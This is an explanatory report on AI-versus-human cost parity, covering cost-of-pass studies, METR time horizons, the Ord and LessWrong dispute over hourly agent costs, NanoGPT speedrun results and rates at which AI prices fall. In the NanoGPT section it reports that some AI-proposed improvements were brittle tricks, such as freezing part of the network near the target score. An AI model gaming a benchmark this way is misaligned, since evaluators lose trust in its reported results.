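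One study tested ten models, released between May 2024 and January 2025, on six sets of problems and ran each model eight times per problem. On the AIME, a set of hard contest mathematics problems, one attempt by OpenAI's o3-mini cost about $0.02 and was right 77% of the time. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives about $0.03 per correct answer, compared with up to $20 for a person.

That division leaves out the problems the model could not solve. When Erol and colleagues worked problem by problem and sent the expert every problem that o3-mini never solved, the average cost was $2.03. The expert cost $20 per problem, so about one problem in ten must have gone to the expert. This raises the cost ratio from 0.0013 to about 0.1, which is still below parity, but o3-mini has no cost per success for the tenth of the problems it never solved. Even with all ten models available, four of the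 six sets contained at least one problem that only the expert could solve. So it is better to date parity for narrow groups of problems of similar difficulty than for a whole benchmark.

The other weakness is that the main results leave out the cost of checking answers, as the researchers themselves show. They had a small model answer difficult science questions by picking at random from four options, so it was right about a quarter of the time, at $0.0002 per correct answer. The best real model, with the expert filling in, averaged $8.07. The random guesser seems cheap only because its cost excludes finding out which answers are right. A person charges about $58 per question, so if checking each answer cost even $15, the guesser would cost $60 per correct answer and fail to reach parity.

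Leaving out the cost of checking can also make extra spending on the model look wasteful. Erol and colleagues found that asking a model three or four times and taking the most common answer never lowered the frontier cost-of-pass. This is expected when only the cost of attempts counts, since tripling that cost lowers the cost per success only if the success rate more than triples. If the operator of the $2 translation model spends three times as much on each attempt and raises its success rate from 20% to 30%, the running cost per success doubles, from $10 to $20. But with checking included, the total falls from $510 to about $353, and the model reaches parity. When checks are expensive, spending more on the model can therefore bring the parity date forward.

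### Comparing agents and people at the same spending

The calculation so far treats a result as either good enough or not, but some work varies by degree. One engineer might make a program 3% faster and another 30%. For such cases, Tom Cunningham's *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a note METR published in July 2026, compares the agent's curve of score against spending with a person's. At a fixed score, Cunningham divides the person's spending by the agent's, which gives the inverse of the cost ratio. Alternatively, the evaluator can give both the same budget and compare their scores.

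For a given skill bar, the two methods give the same parity date. Suppose a person needs $1,000 to reach a score of 70. An agent is at parity exactly when it scores at least 70 on a $1,000 budget, because it can then reach the bar for $1,000 or less.

The *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. If the curves of score against budget for agents and people cross only once, agents have reached parity for every score that a person can reach with a budget below the horizon, and for none that requires a larger budget. METR generally draws the agent's curve flattening sooner, because on most tasks agents improve quickly and then stall while people keep improving. Tracking the horizon over time would give a series of parity dates, each for a higher score.

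METR (2026) illustrates the method with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimates, very roughly, that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. An agent that spent $10,000 would therefore have to find an improvement of about 4% to match the human cost. The $10,000 has to include the computing for the agent's experiments as well as the cost of running the agent itself, or the comparison will be biased in the agent's favour.

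The expenditure horizon is hard to estimate when the two curves have similar slopes, because a small error in either curve moves the crossing point a long way. If agents do better at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon is undefined.

### Whose wage

Employers pay for benefits as well as wages. In the American figures that Svanberg and colleagues used, wages were 69% of what employers spent on workers, so the full cost was about 1.45 times the wage. Counting benefits cuts the number of bakers needed to justify the freshness checker from about 220 to about 150.

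The country matters more. Erol and colleagues estimated the human cost of their problems at American rates and then at Indian rates:

| Problem | Human cost, US | Human cost, India |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science question | $58 | $23–29 |
| Contest mathematics problem (AIME) | $9–20 | $2.84–4.55 |
| School mathematics problem | $2–3.50 | $0.25–0.56 |
| Two-digit addition | $0.01–0.02 | $0.0013–0.0021 |

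The last row shows that the date of parity can depend on which country's wages are used. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, cost about $0.0023 per correct sum, well under the American figure but slightly over the Indian one. GPT-4o mini, released that July, cost about $0.00005. Among the models tested, language models clearly passed parity on addition in May for an American employer and by July for an Indian one. The dates are only two months apart because the price fell so far so fast. If prices fell slowly, the same gap in wages could separate them by years.

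Whose time should set the human cost is also debatable. The $58 for a science question is the $100 an hour paid to experts multiplied by the roughly 35 minutes that skilled non-experts took. An expert in the right field might be quicker, and a non-expert would be cheaper per hour but less likely to be right. Erol and colleagues also assume that their human experts always succeed. To make that more plausible, they use the top of each cost range, and a higher human cost makes parity come earlier.

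The sensible figure for the human cost is what the buyer would pay locally for someone who meets the skill bar, divided by that person's success rate. The cost ratio is worth calculating at both a low and a high wage. If it is 0.01 at one and 0.03 at the other, the system has reached parity at either wage, though the choice of wage may still affect the date of parity.

### List price or true cost

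Most published costs, including those in cost-of-pass, come from multiplying the amount of text a model reads and writes by the provider's list price. Providers may charge more than it costs them to run the model, as Anthropic did on average in 2025, or less, to win customers from a rival. A parity date based on a price below the running cost is correct for the buyer, who did pay less than a translator would have charged, but it is too early for a forecaster who wants to know when AI could do the work cheaply without a subsidy.

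Outsiders can rarely see a provider's true costs, but they can reduce the error this causes. Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. These hosts compete on price and don't have to recover the cost of training the model, so their prices are probably a better guide to running cost than the price of a model with only one seller. A low cost ratio also leaves room for error. If the ratio is 0.1 at list price and nearly all of the cost is computing, parity is false only if the provider charges less than a tenth of its own costs. Where checking makes up most of the cost, a subsidy hardly matters. Doubling the price of the $2 translation model would raise its cost per success from $510 to $520.

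### Why long tasks are harder

A person who charges by the hour charges twice as much for a task that takes twice as long. An agent's running and checking costs per attempt also grow with the length of the task, and it needs more attempts because it is less likely to succeed at longer tasks.

Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of *H* hours and is equally likely to go wrong in any hour of the work. It succeeds on half of the tasks of length *H*, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. The expected number of attempts on a task of *t* hours is 2^(*t*/*H*), and

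cost ratio = (running cost per hour + checking cost per hour) ÷ hourly wage × 2^(*t*/*H*)

Hours here are measured in human working time. Suppose the horizon is 8 hours, running the agent costs $5 an hour, checking costs $10 an hour and a person earns $50 an hour. A single attempt then costs 30% of what the person would charge, whatever the length of the task. The table gives the cost ratio if the risk of failure is constant and if it falls as the agent gets further into a task, as it does for people. In the second case, the number of attempts is 2^((*t*/*H*)^0.7).

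| Task length | Success rate, constant risk | Cost ratio, constant risk | Success rate, falling risk | Cost ratio, falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 84% | 0.36 | 77% | 0.39 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.6 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 1.2 | 32% | 0.93 |
| 40 hours | 3% | 9.6 | 12% | 2.5 |
| 80 hours | 0.1% | 307 | 3% | 9.7 |

The agent is clearly cheaper than a person for a day's work but far more expensive for two weeks' work. The choice between the two assumptions about risk matters little for short tasks but changes the result by a factor of about thirty for the longest. Early measurements of software agents fit both assumptions about equally well, partly because few tests covered very long tasks.

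Parity on long tasks depends mainly on agents becoming more reliable, even if computing prices fall quickly. Assuming constant risk, this agent is at parity for tasks of up to about 14 hours. If running it became free, the limit would rise only to just under 19 hours, because people would still have to check the work. Doubling its time horizon would raise the limit to about 28 hours.

The hourly running cost may not stay constant either. Ord, who estimated what software agents cost per hour of human-equivalent work, found that some people assumed a task's total cost stayed the same as agents took on longer tasks, while others assumed it grew exponentially.

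These ratios assume that the agent starts over after every failure, which isn't necessary if the task can be split. If a 40-hour task splits into five 8-hour parts that can be checked separately, the cost ratio drops from 9.6 to 0.6, before counting the cost of handing over the work and joining the parts. Software can often be split this way, and automated tests can check many of the parts at almost no cost. A legal strategy or a research plan is harder to divide, and a mistake in the first part may not show until the last.

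## How expensive first demonstrations are compared with human labour

The choice between first demonstration and cost parity matters only if the AI costs more than human labour when it first succeeds; otherwise the two dates coincide. Most of the evidence on relative cost comes from METR's software tasks, and interpretations of it differ widely. In December 2025 Toby Ord put the hourly cost of one leading model at almost three times that of a human engineer. In 2026 an analyst replying to Ord on the forum LessWrong put the cost of leading models at about 3% of the human cost.

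### What a time horizon measures

METR runs each AI agent on a collection of software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each one. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length. In its simplest form the curve is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *H* is 4 hours and *b* is 1. The agent then succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

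Because *t* measures human time, it also gives a rough human cost. Four hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour comes to $480.

METR (2026) found that the longest horizon of any model on the original set of tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Progress has since been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve.

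METR's headline horizons disregard cost, so METR lets each agent use enough *tokens* (the chunks of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for) for its success rate to level off. When Ord asked for the cost data, METR explained that total spending would mislead him, because it had spent just enough to reach the plateau for some models and many times more than needed for others.

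### Ord's hourly costs

Ord took another approach, using a chart from METR's page on GPT-5 that shows the time horizon each model reached at each level of spending per task. The human line is almost straight, while the models' curves rise and then flatten.

Ord divides the spending at any point on a curve by the horizon to get an *hourly cost*, the price of having the agent do work that would take a person an hour. He focuses mainly on two points on each curve.

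The *sweet spot* is the level of spending at which the hourly cost is lowest. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon up to that point, after which returns diminish. The *saturation point* is where the agent has gained most of what it can from extra spending. Ord puts it where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He admits that this ratio of one tenth is somewhat arbitrary, but the saturation point is closer than the sweet spot to what METR measures when it reports a horizon.

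The table shows some of the figures Ord read off the chart. The last column compares the agent's cost, assuming it spends its full budget on every attempt and fails half the time, with his figure of $120 an hour for a human engineer.

| Model | Point on the curve | Hourly cost | Cost ratio, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.007 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 | 0.22 |
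| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | about $13 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | 2 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 0.67 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 5.8 |

With a budget of $525, o3 has an even chance of finishing a job that an engineer would do for $180. But at the task length where its hourly cost is lowest, o3 is cheaper than the engineer, even counting the cost of its failed attempts. Whether its first success at a task came before cost parity therefore depends on the task's length.

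Ord's main question was whether hourly costs rise as models improve. If the horizon triples in a year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the task cost instead grows sixfold, the hourly cost doubles. On the chart, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Sweet-spot costs varied by a factor of 100, from $0.40 to $40 an hour, while horizons varied by a factor of about 15.

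He concluded that there was "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that for some models they were now close to human costs. If so, part of METR's trend came from spending that could not keep growing, and practical use would fall further behind the trend. The parity lag would then get longer with each new level of capability.

Ord suspected that the true costs of OpenAI's models might be several times lower than the chart showed. He was puzzled that they looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's models, and noticed that METR had estimated their prices from those of o1, an earlier model. At a quarter of the price, o3's $350 an hour would be about $88, which is less than the engineer charges, but half the attempts fail, so each success would still cost about $175 per hour of work. The chart also covered only a few models, and Ord did not plot hourly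 cost against release date. Some curves turned up at the very end because those models did not submit answers until the last moment, so it is hard to tell where the curves had flattened.

A later METR chart, which measured tokens used instead of dollars spent, also showed that longer horizons went with higher usage. The gap between OpenAI's models and the others was smaller on this chart, which fits Ord's suspicion about the prices.

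### Bigger jobs or a bigger share of the wage

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* gives two reasons why frontier tasks might cost more than they did a year ago: the tasks are bigger, or the model spends a larger fraction of what a person would charge. Only the second would mean that AI is becoming more expensive relative to human labour.

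Suppose one model does one-hour tasks for $4 and its successor does four-hour tasks for $16. An engineer would cost $120 for the shorter task and $480 for the longer one, so both models cost one-thirtieth as much as the engineer. If the successor instead needed $160 for the four-hour task, it would cost one-third as much as the engineer, and another tenfold rise in the ratio would make the next model more than three times as expensive as the engineer. Cost parity would then come later than first demonstration, which cannot happen while the ratio stays at one-thirtieth.

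Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suspected that most of the gains in 2025 did not depend on spending much more relative to human cost. It expected exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose success probably did depend on this. Its argument used invented curves, so it needed to be checked against real runs.

### A ratio of about 3%

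The LessWrong reply, also published on Redwood Research's blog, provided that check. The analyst estimated the cost of each run in METR's public data by multiplying its token count by the average of the model's input and output token prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The analyst then divided that cost by METR's figure for the human cost of the same task to get a cost ratio.

For each model, the analyst kept the successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon (roughly three to five hours for a model with a four-hour horizon). For current leading models, the median ratio of AI cost to human cost was about 3%, or $3.60 an hour against an engineer's $120. The ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

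The analyst then tested how much progress would slow down if the operator refused to pay more than a set share of the human cost. The test measured an affordable horizon, the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing within the limit. A success that costs too much counts as a failure. After 2024, the horizon's estimated doubling time was between 3.0 and 3.3 months, whether there was no limit or a limit of a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost.

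The limits did shorten the horizons, and the size of that effect can be used to estimate the parity lag. If a limit halves every model's horizon and horizons double every three months, each level of capability arrives three months later under the limit. For Claude Opus 4, the model the analyst shows in detail, tighter limits shortened the horizon only modestly. This implies that the lag on these tasks is a matter of months at most, even to reach costs far below parity.

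### Why the two analyses disagree

Ord and the analyst both started from METR's data. The analyst attributes the gap between $350 an hour and a few dollars to Ord dividing a maximum by something close to a typical value.

To draw its cost curves, METR ran each model once, then calculated what its success rate would have been at lower spending limits, counting any run unfinished at a given limit as a failure. The horizontal axis therefore shows the most the agent may spend on any one task, which is usually well above what it actually spends. The horizon at a given limit also depends on successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, because METR fits the curve to all the tasks at once.

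A hypothetical model spends exactly $2 for each hour of human work it replaces. It does one-hour tasks for $2 and some four-hour tasks for $8. With a limit of $2 per task, all its four-hour successes count as failures, so the fitted horizon is short. With a limit of $8, they count as successes, and the horizon rises to, say, 1.6 hours. Ord's method divides the $8 limit by 1.6 hours, which gives $5 an hour, two and a half times the true figure.

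In the real data, the median cost of GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, but the spending limit had to exceed $10 before the fitted horizon reached that range. The analyst applied Ord's method to several models and got $5 to $59 an hour, 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near the horizon. The mean cost was also much lower than Ord's method implied. An error that varies this much between models could also create a false trend.

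The criticism holds if the aim is to estimate the typical cost of a task. An operator who allows $10 per task pays only $1.29 if the agent finishes at that cost. Ord's figure is closer to the cost of a failed attempt, which may well use up the whole allowance, and half of the attempts fail at the 50% horizon.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) casts further doubt on comparisons of hourly cost along a single curve. Fithian, a statistician, refitted the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An agent that can do two-minute tasks may need little extra money to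 do thirty-minute ones, which would make its hourly cost drop steeply over that range and then rise again. Some of the apparent sweet spot could therefore come from the tasks rather than the model.

### Are the successes just the cheap ones?

The 3% figure probably understates what the work costs because it is a median over successful runs only. At any given length, some tasks are easier for AI than others, and the agent tends to succeed on those and finish them quickly. The analyst gives this as the likely reason why longer successful tasks had, if anything, lower cost ratios than shorter ones.

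At the 50% horizon, the buyer pays for one failure per success on average. If the success costs 3% of the human cost, the failure would have to cost 97%, more than thirty times as much, for the total to reach parity. When the analyst included failed runs, the median ratios of AI to human cost rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily on failed attempts, and hardly moved for most other models. All the medians stayed well below 1.

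The analyst also repeated the comparison at the 80% horizon, where a model completes most tasks, so its successes are less likely to be limited to the easy ones. The ratios again stayed below 1 and showed no upward trend, though o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive.

The results with a spending limit are less vulnerable to selection than the median, because they count all the tasks at a given length and the limit rules out expensive failures. If the operator stops every attempt once it has cost one thirty-second of the human price, half of the attempts at the affordable horizon succeed within that limit. Each success therefore costs on average at most one-sixteenth of the human price, or about 6%, including the cost of failed attempts.

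Tasks that the model never solves have no first demonstration yet, so they don't bear directly on the lag, but they will have one later, and it may cost more. A more precise test would include only tasks that no earlier model had solved and measure the cost of the first success on each. The runs near a new model's horizon mix those tasks with ones that older models could already do.

These figures exclude the cost of checking the agent's work, which METR's benchmark does not count. With a 50% success rate and running costs at 1/32 of the wage, the agent remains cheaper than a person as long as checking each attempt costs less than about 47% of what the person would charge for the task. Automated tests easily cost less than that, but having an engineer read and understand every line of a large program might not.

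### How solid the human side is

The ratio of AI cost to human cost depends on an estimate of the human cost, which is often a guess for the longest tasks. METR's updated task set of January 2026 includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a post that criticises how much people infer from METR's trend, the data had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range that leading models passed through in 2025. The cost ratio for a single model in that period may therefore depend on a handful of tasks.

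ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in METR's human task times would affect its time horizons and their doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were more sensitive. If METR's times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size in the human cost would turn an AI-to-human cost ratio of 3% into about 7% or 1.3%. Counting the failed attempts of METR's human testers raised the estimated human times, which lengthened the horizons by 28–47% and would lower the cost ratio.

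Errors in the human times are unlikely to move the ratio of AI cost to human cost past 1. They could matter more for the claim that the ratio isn't rising, if the people METR recruited for the hardest tasks were also its strongest, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Strong engineers finish sooner, so METR would then underestimate the human cost of hard tasks and make newer models look relatively more expensive than they are, and the true ratio may be falling.

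Estimating the cost ratio at a model's horizon requires knowing roughly where that horizon is, and it is becoming harder to locate. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the horizon of Opus 4.6, because the agent succeeded on nearly every task METR had. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

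### When somebody spends more on purpose

First demonstrations can be expensive even when the ratio of AI to human cost at METR's horizon is low. A time horizon is based on success rates over many tasks, with one agent working on each until extra tokens stop helping. Someone who wants to be first to solve a particular problem can instead run thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. If the model costs 3% as much as a person, they can make many attempts before spending as much as the person would cost.

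The gain from spending more depends on how fast the returns diminish. For problems whose answers are easy to check, Redwood Research imagines a part of the curve where eight times the spending doubles the horizon. Each doubling then multiplies the ratio of AI cost to human cost by four, because AI spending rises eightfold while the human cost doubles. Starting from 3%, the ratio goes to 12%, 48% and then 192%. It passes 100% after about two and a half doublings, at tasks nearly six times as long as the original horizon. With horizons doubling every three months, an operator who spent up to the human price could demonstrate a capability seven or eight months before it appeared in a cheap run. An operator who spent more than that could be earlier still, with a first demonstration that cost more than human labour.

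An extreme example from METR is AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. It got almost nothing right with a single try, but its accuracy passed 15% with 1,000 tries and 30% with a million.

METR's trend is a record of first demonstrations in the sense that METR does not limit spending on AI runs to what a person would cost. But if the runs cost only a few per cent of that amount, METR's dates are also close to the dates of cost parity, at least for tasks that are cheap to check. A determined and wealthy operator may have achieved the true first demonstration before either date.

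### NanoGPT and other recent prices

METR's newest direct comparison gives a much higher ratio. In July 2026, METR reported on six models it had run on the NanoGPT speedrun, with budgets of up to $10,000 per run. It estimated that human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimate of the effort behind each record, which suggested about 16 hours of work.

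Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found nothing that survived a second check. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, improved the record by about 1.5%. Its expenditure horizon was $3,300, so a person was better value at larger budgets. If a person could have found the same 1.5% for $3,750, the $10,000 run had a cost ratio of about 2.7. At the same rate, GPT-5.5's improvement of about 1% gives a ratio of 4.

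The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain, and half of GPT-5.5's, was worth accepting. Counting only those portions raises the ratios to about 4.4 and 8. Some of the rejected changes were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network once the score was very close to the target.

These ratios are uncertain. Experiments on rented processors made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup was wasteful because it gave each agent constant use of 32 processors. The human price leaves out computing altogether, although the two contestants said their computing costs were modest. The price of human progress is also a guess. At $1,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8 matches a person only up to a budget of $120, while at $10,000 per 1% it does so up to $14,400. Still, one would expect first demonstrations to cost more than a person when the task requires many costly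 experiments on a problem that people have already optimised heavily.

Outside software research, the costs are closer to the LessWrong figures. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks from several occupations. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent running GPT-4o cost $0.94 and one running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39, or about 0.04 and 0.1 times as much. But these are costs per task attempted, and the researchers expected savings only once the agents' work was good enough. Leaving out the cost of checking, the Sonnet agent would roughly match the human cost per successful task if it succeeded one time in ten.

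Prices per hour need more care, because agents and people get different amounts done in an hour. *AgentTime* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol and Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and its main experiment took about 1,700 hours of running time. At list prices, that came to between $43 and $51 an hour, depending on how much of the side work is included. However, the agents in the occupational study took 88% less time than people on tasks that both completed, so they did an hour of human work in about seven minutes. If the newer agents were equally quick, an hour's worth of human work would cost $5 or $6. The headline of *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from Latent.Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, gives a similar figure of under $6 an hour.

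Combining a speed from one study with a price from another gives a crude estimate, and neither number is adjusted for bad work. For the tasks that Hong took from Epoch AI's own staff, there is no cost ratio to calculate, however low the token price, because no model had met the employee standard.

### Denain's reply: expensive for how long?

Denain, who replied to Ord for Epoch AI in February 2026, points out that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it was released. Ord's chart therefore shows what capabilities cost when they are new, but not what they cost a year later, when a smaller model can match the old one.

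Denain's example is an AI that can perfectly rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model, a task Anson Ho's agent failed. Suppose the first success costs $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the fastest rate Denain considers, the same job costs $5,000 a year later. If a web developer would charge $5,000, the AI reaches cost parity one year after that first success. At the slower rate of fivefold a year, parity takes about seventeen months.

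Ord had said much the same about waiting for prices to fall, so the two disagree less than they seem to. It is still disputed whether the wait gets longer as AI improves. That depends on the ratio of AI cost to human cost at first demonstration. Suppose this ratio starts above 1 and doubles with each year's new capabilities, while the price of each old capability falls tenfold a year. Each year then adds about 3.6 months to the lag, since log 2 ÷ log 10 is 0.3 of a year. If the starting ratio stays the same, so does the lag. The analyst's figures for METR's tasks suggest that the ratio is flat and far below 1, in which case there is no lag. For work like the NanoGPT runs, nobody has yet measured the ratio often enough to know how it is changing.

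## How quickly the extra cost disappears

If a first demonstration costs more than a person would charge, the parity lag depends on how much more it costs and how fast the cost of the same work falls. Call the cost ratio at the first demonstration *m*. Suppose that the cost of doing the task to the same standard falls by a factor of *f* each year, and that the human wage doesn't change. After *t* years the cost ratio is *m* ÷ *f*ᵗ. The system reaches parity when this equals 1, which happens when *f*ᵗ = *m*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

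parity lag = ln(*m*) ÷ ln(*f*) years

| Cost ratio at first demonstration | Cost falls 3× a year | 5× a year | 10× a year | 13× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year | 0.9 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.7 years |

Epoch AI's latest estimate for AI is a thirteenfold fall in cost each year, and at that rate a hundredfold excess lasts about 1.8 years. The formula can also give the rate of decline from the time taken. The invented translation system's cost ratio fell from 12.5 to 1 in eighteen months, so its cost per success fell about 5.4-fold a year.

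An error in *m* has little effect on the lag. If the first success cost twice as much as estimated, the lag grows by about three months when costs fall thirteenfold a year, and by under eight months when they fall threefold. An error in *f* multiplies every lag by the same factor, and changing *f* from thirteenfold to threefold makes all of them 2.3 times as long.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, notes that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles. If a person would solve one for $5 (an assumed figure), *m* is 600. The lag is then about two and a half years if the cost falls thirteenfold a year, and about four years if it falls fivefold a year, the slower of the two rates in Denain's reply to Ord.

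### The price of thought

Epoch AI's estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score over a period of about three years. It counts the cheapest way to reach each score, regardless of which model is used or how much the model has to write. The study uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

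On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter. After four quarters, about 8% of the original cost is left (0.53⁴), which gives the thirteenfold figure. The cost fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on the game puzzles and 16 to 19 on mathematics. Rougher evidence suggests that prices had been falling at a similar pace since OpenAI fully released GPT-3 in November 2021.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question. That is a 725-fold drop, or about eighty-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

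However, the o3 model never cost more than a person on these questions. Erol and colleagues estimated that a person would charge about $58 for a graduate-level science question, so the cost ratio was already around 0.005 when the model came out. In this case, Epoch measured a further fall in the cost of a capability that was already cheaper than human work. Anyone who applies the thirteenfold rate to a task whose first success cost a hundred times the human wage is assuming that expensive work gets cheaper at the same pace as exam questions.

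That assumption is plausible, because better models and cheaper chips help with most kinds of work, but the cost of hard tasks may not fall smoothly. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), an account of the Epoch study, costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A forecast of parity on such a task based on the average rate would have been too optimistic for more than a year and might then have become too pessimistic within weeks.

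### A rate that slows with age

The average combines a fast early decline with a slower later one. When AI first reaches a given score, the cost of matching it falls 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

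Release order may also help explain why the cost of reaching a new score falls faster than the cost of reaching an old one. Developers often release a large model first and a smaller, cheaper one soon afterwards. If the small model matches the large one's score, the recorded cost of that score falls sharply within a few weeks. There is no comparable drop for an old score that many small models have already reached.

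To see what the slowdown does to the lag, suppose that the logarithm of the annual factor falls in a straight line from ln 75 to ln 4.7 over the first two years and then stays there. During those two years, the logarithm of the total price drop after *t* years is

4.32*t* − 0.69*t*²

A hundredfold excess disappears when this equals ln 100, about 4.61. That happens after about 1.4 years. The table compares this with a steady thirteenfold fall.

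| Cost ratio at first demonstration | Lag at a steady 13× a year | Lag if the fall slows from 75× to 4.7× |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |

The slowdown shortens the lag for demonstrations that cost up to about a thousand times the parity price and lengthens it for more expensive ones. After two years the price has fallen about 350-fold on the slowing path and 169-fold on the steady one, but the steady path then gradually catches up.

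The last row depends on a guess about what happens after two years. If the price decline kept slowing at the same pace instead of settling at 4.7-fold a year, the price would stop dropping after about three years, at roughly one eight-hundredth of its starting level, and a thousandfold excess would never disappear. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows why the thirteenfold rate is a poor basis for forecasting parity a decade ahead.

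### Why the same performance gets cheaper

The price of one AI answer is the product of four things:

price = tokens used × computing per token × cost of computing × provider's markup

Each has its own reasons for falling.

Smaller models need less computing per token. According to Epoch AI's earlier study of prices per token, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond when it came out in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024 Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, scored 53% at $0.12 per million. Developers get more out of small models by training them on better data, including text written by larger models. They also build models that use only part of the network for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues found that among open-weight models, mixture-of-experts models make up much of the price-performance frontier at moderate and high cost.

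The number of tokens used per question can rise or fall. A newer model may reach the right answer in fewer steps, which lowers the buyer's cost even if the price per token is unchanged. But models that reason at length before answering may cost more per question, even at a low price per token, because they use so many tokens.

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, cheaper chips alone would take eleven and a half years to remove a hundredfold excess in cost. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending.

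Competition cuts the provider's markup. The price can drop suddenly soon after a release, when a rival matches the new model, but competition can't lower it by more than the markup. For example, cutting Anthropic's 2025 prices to its running costs would have been a one-time reduction by a factor of about 1.7.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much each of these causes contributes. They combined Epoch AI's benchmark results with archived price lists to calculate the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark between April 2024 and November 2025. They kept only the models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them, and estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

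Open-weight models help separate the causes of falling prices. Their prices stay close to running costs, so most of the fall in those prices should come from better technology. Dividing the rate of price decline for all models by the rate for open-weight models gives an estimate of the effect of competition. Dividing the open-weight rate by the rate of decline in hardware costs, assumed to be 30% a year, leaves the improvement in algorithms, defined broadly to include smaller models, better training data and fewer tokens.

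| Factor by which cost fell each year | GPQA Diamond | AIME (contest mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The estimates for algorithms are nearly identical on the two benchmarks, and competition accounts for almost all of the difference in the totals. The algorithmic rate of about threefold a year is therefore the safest of these figures to apply to other tasks. At that rate, a hundredfold excess cost would take 4.2 years to disappear if chips stopped improving and markups stopped falling. With hardware progress included, it would take about three years.

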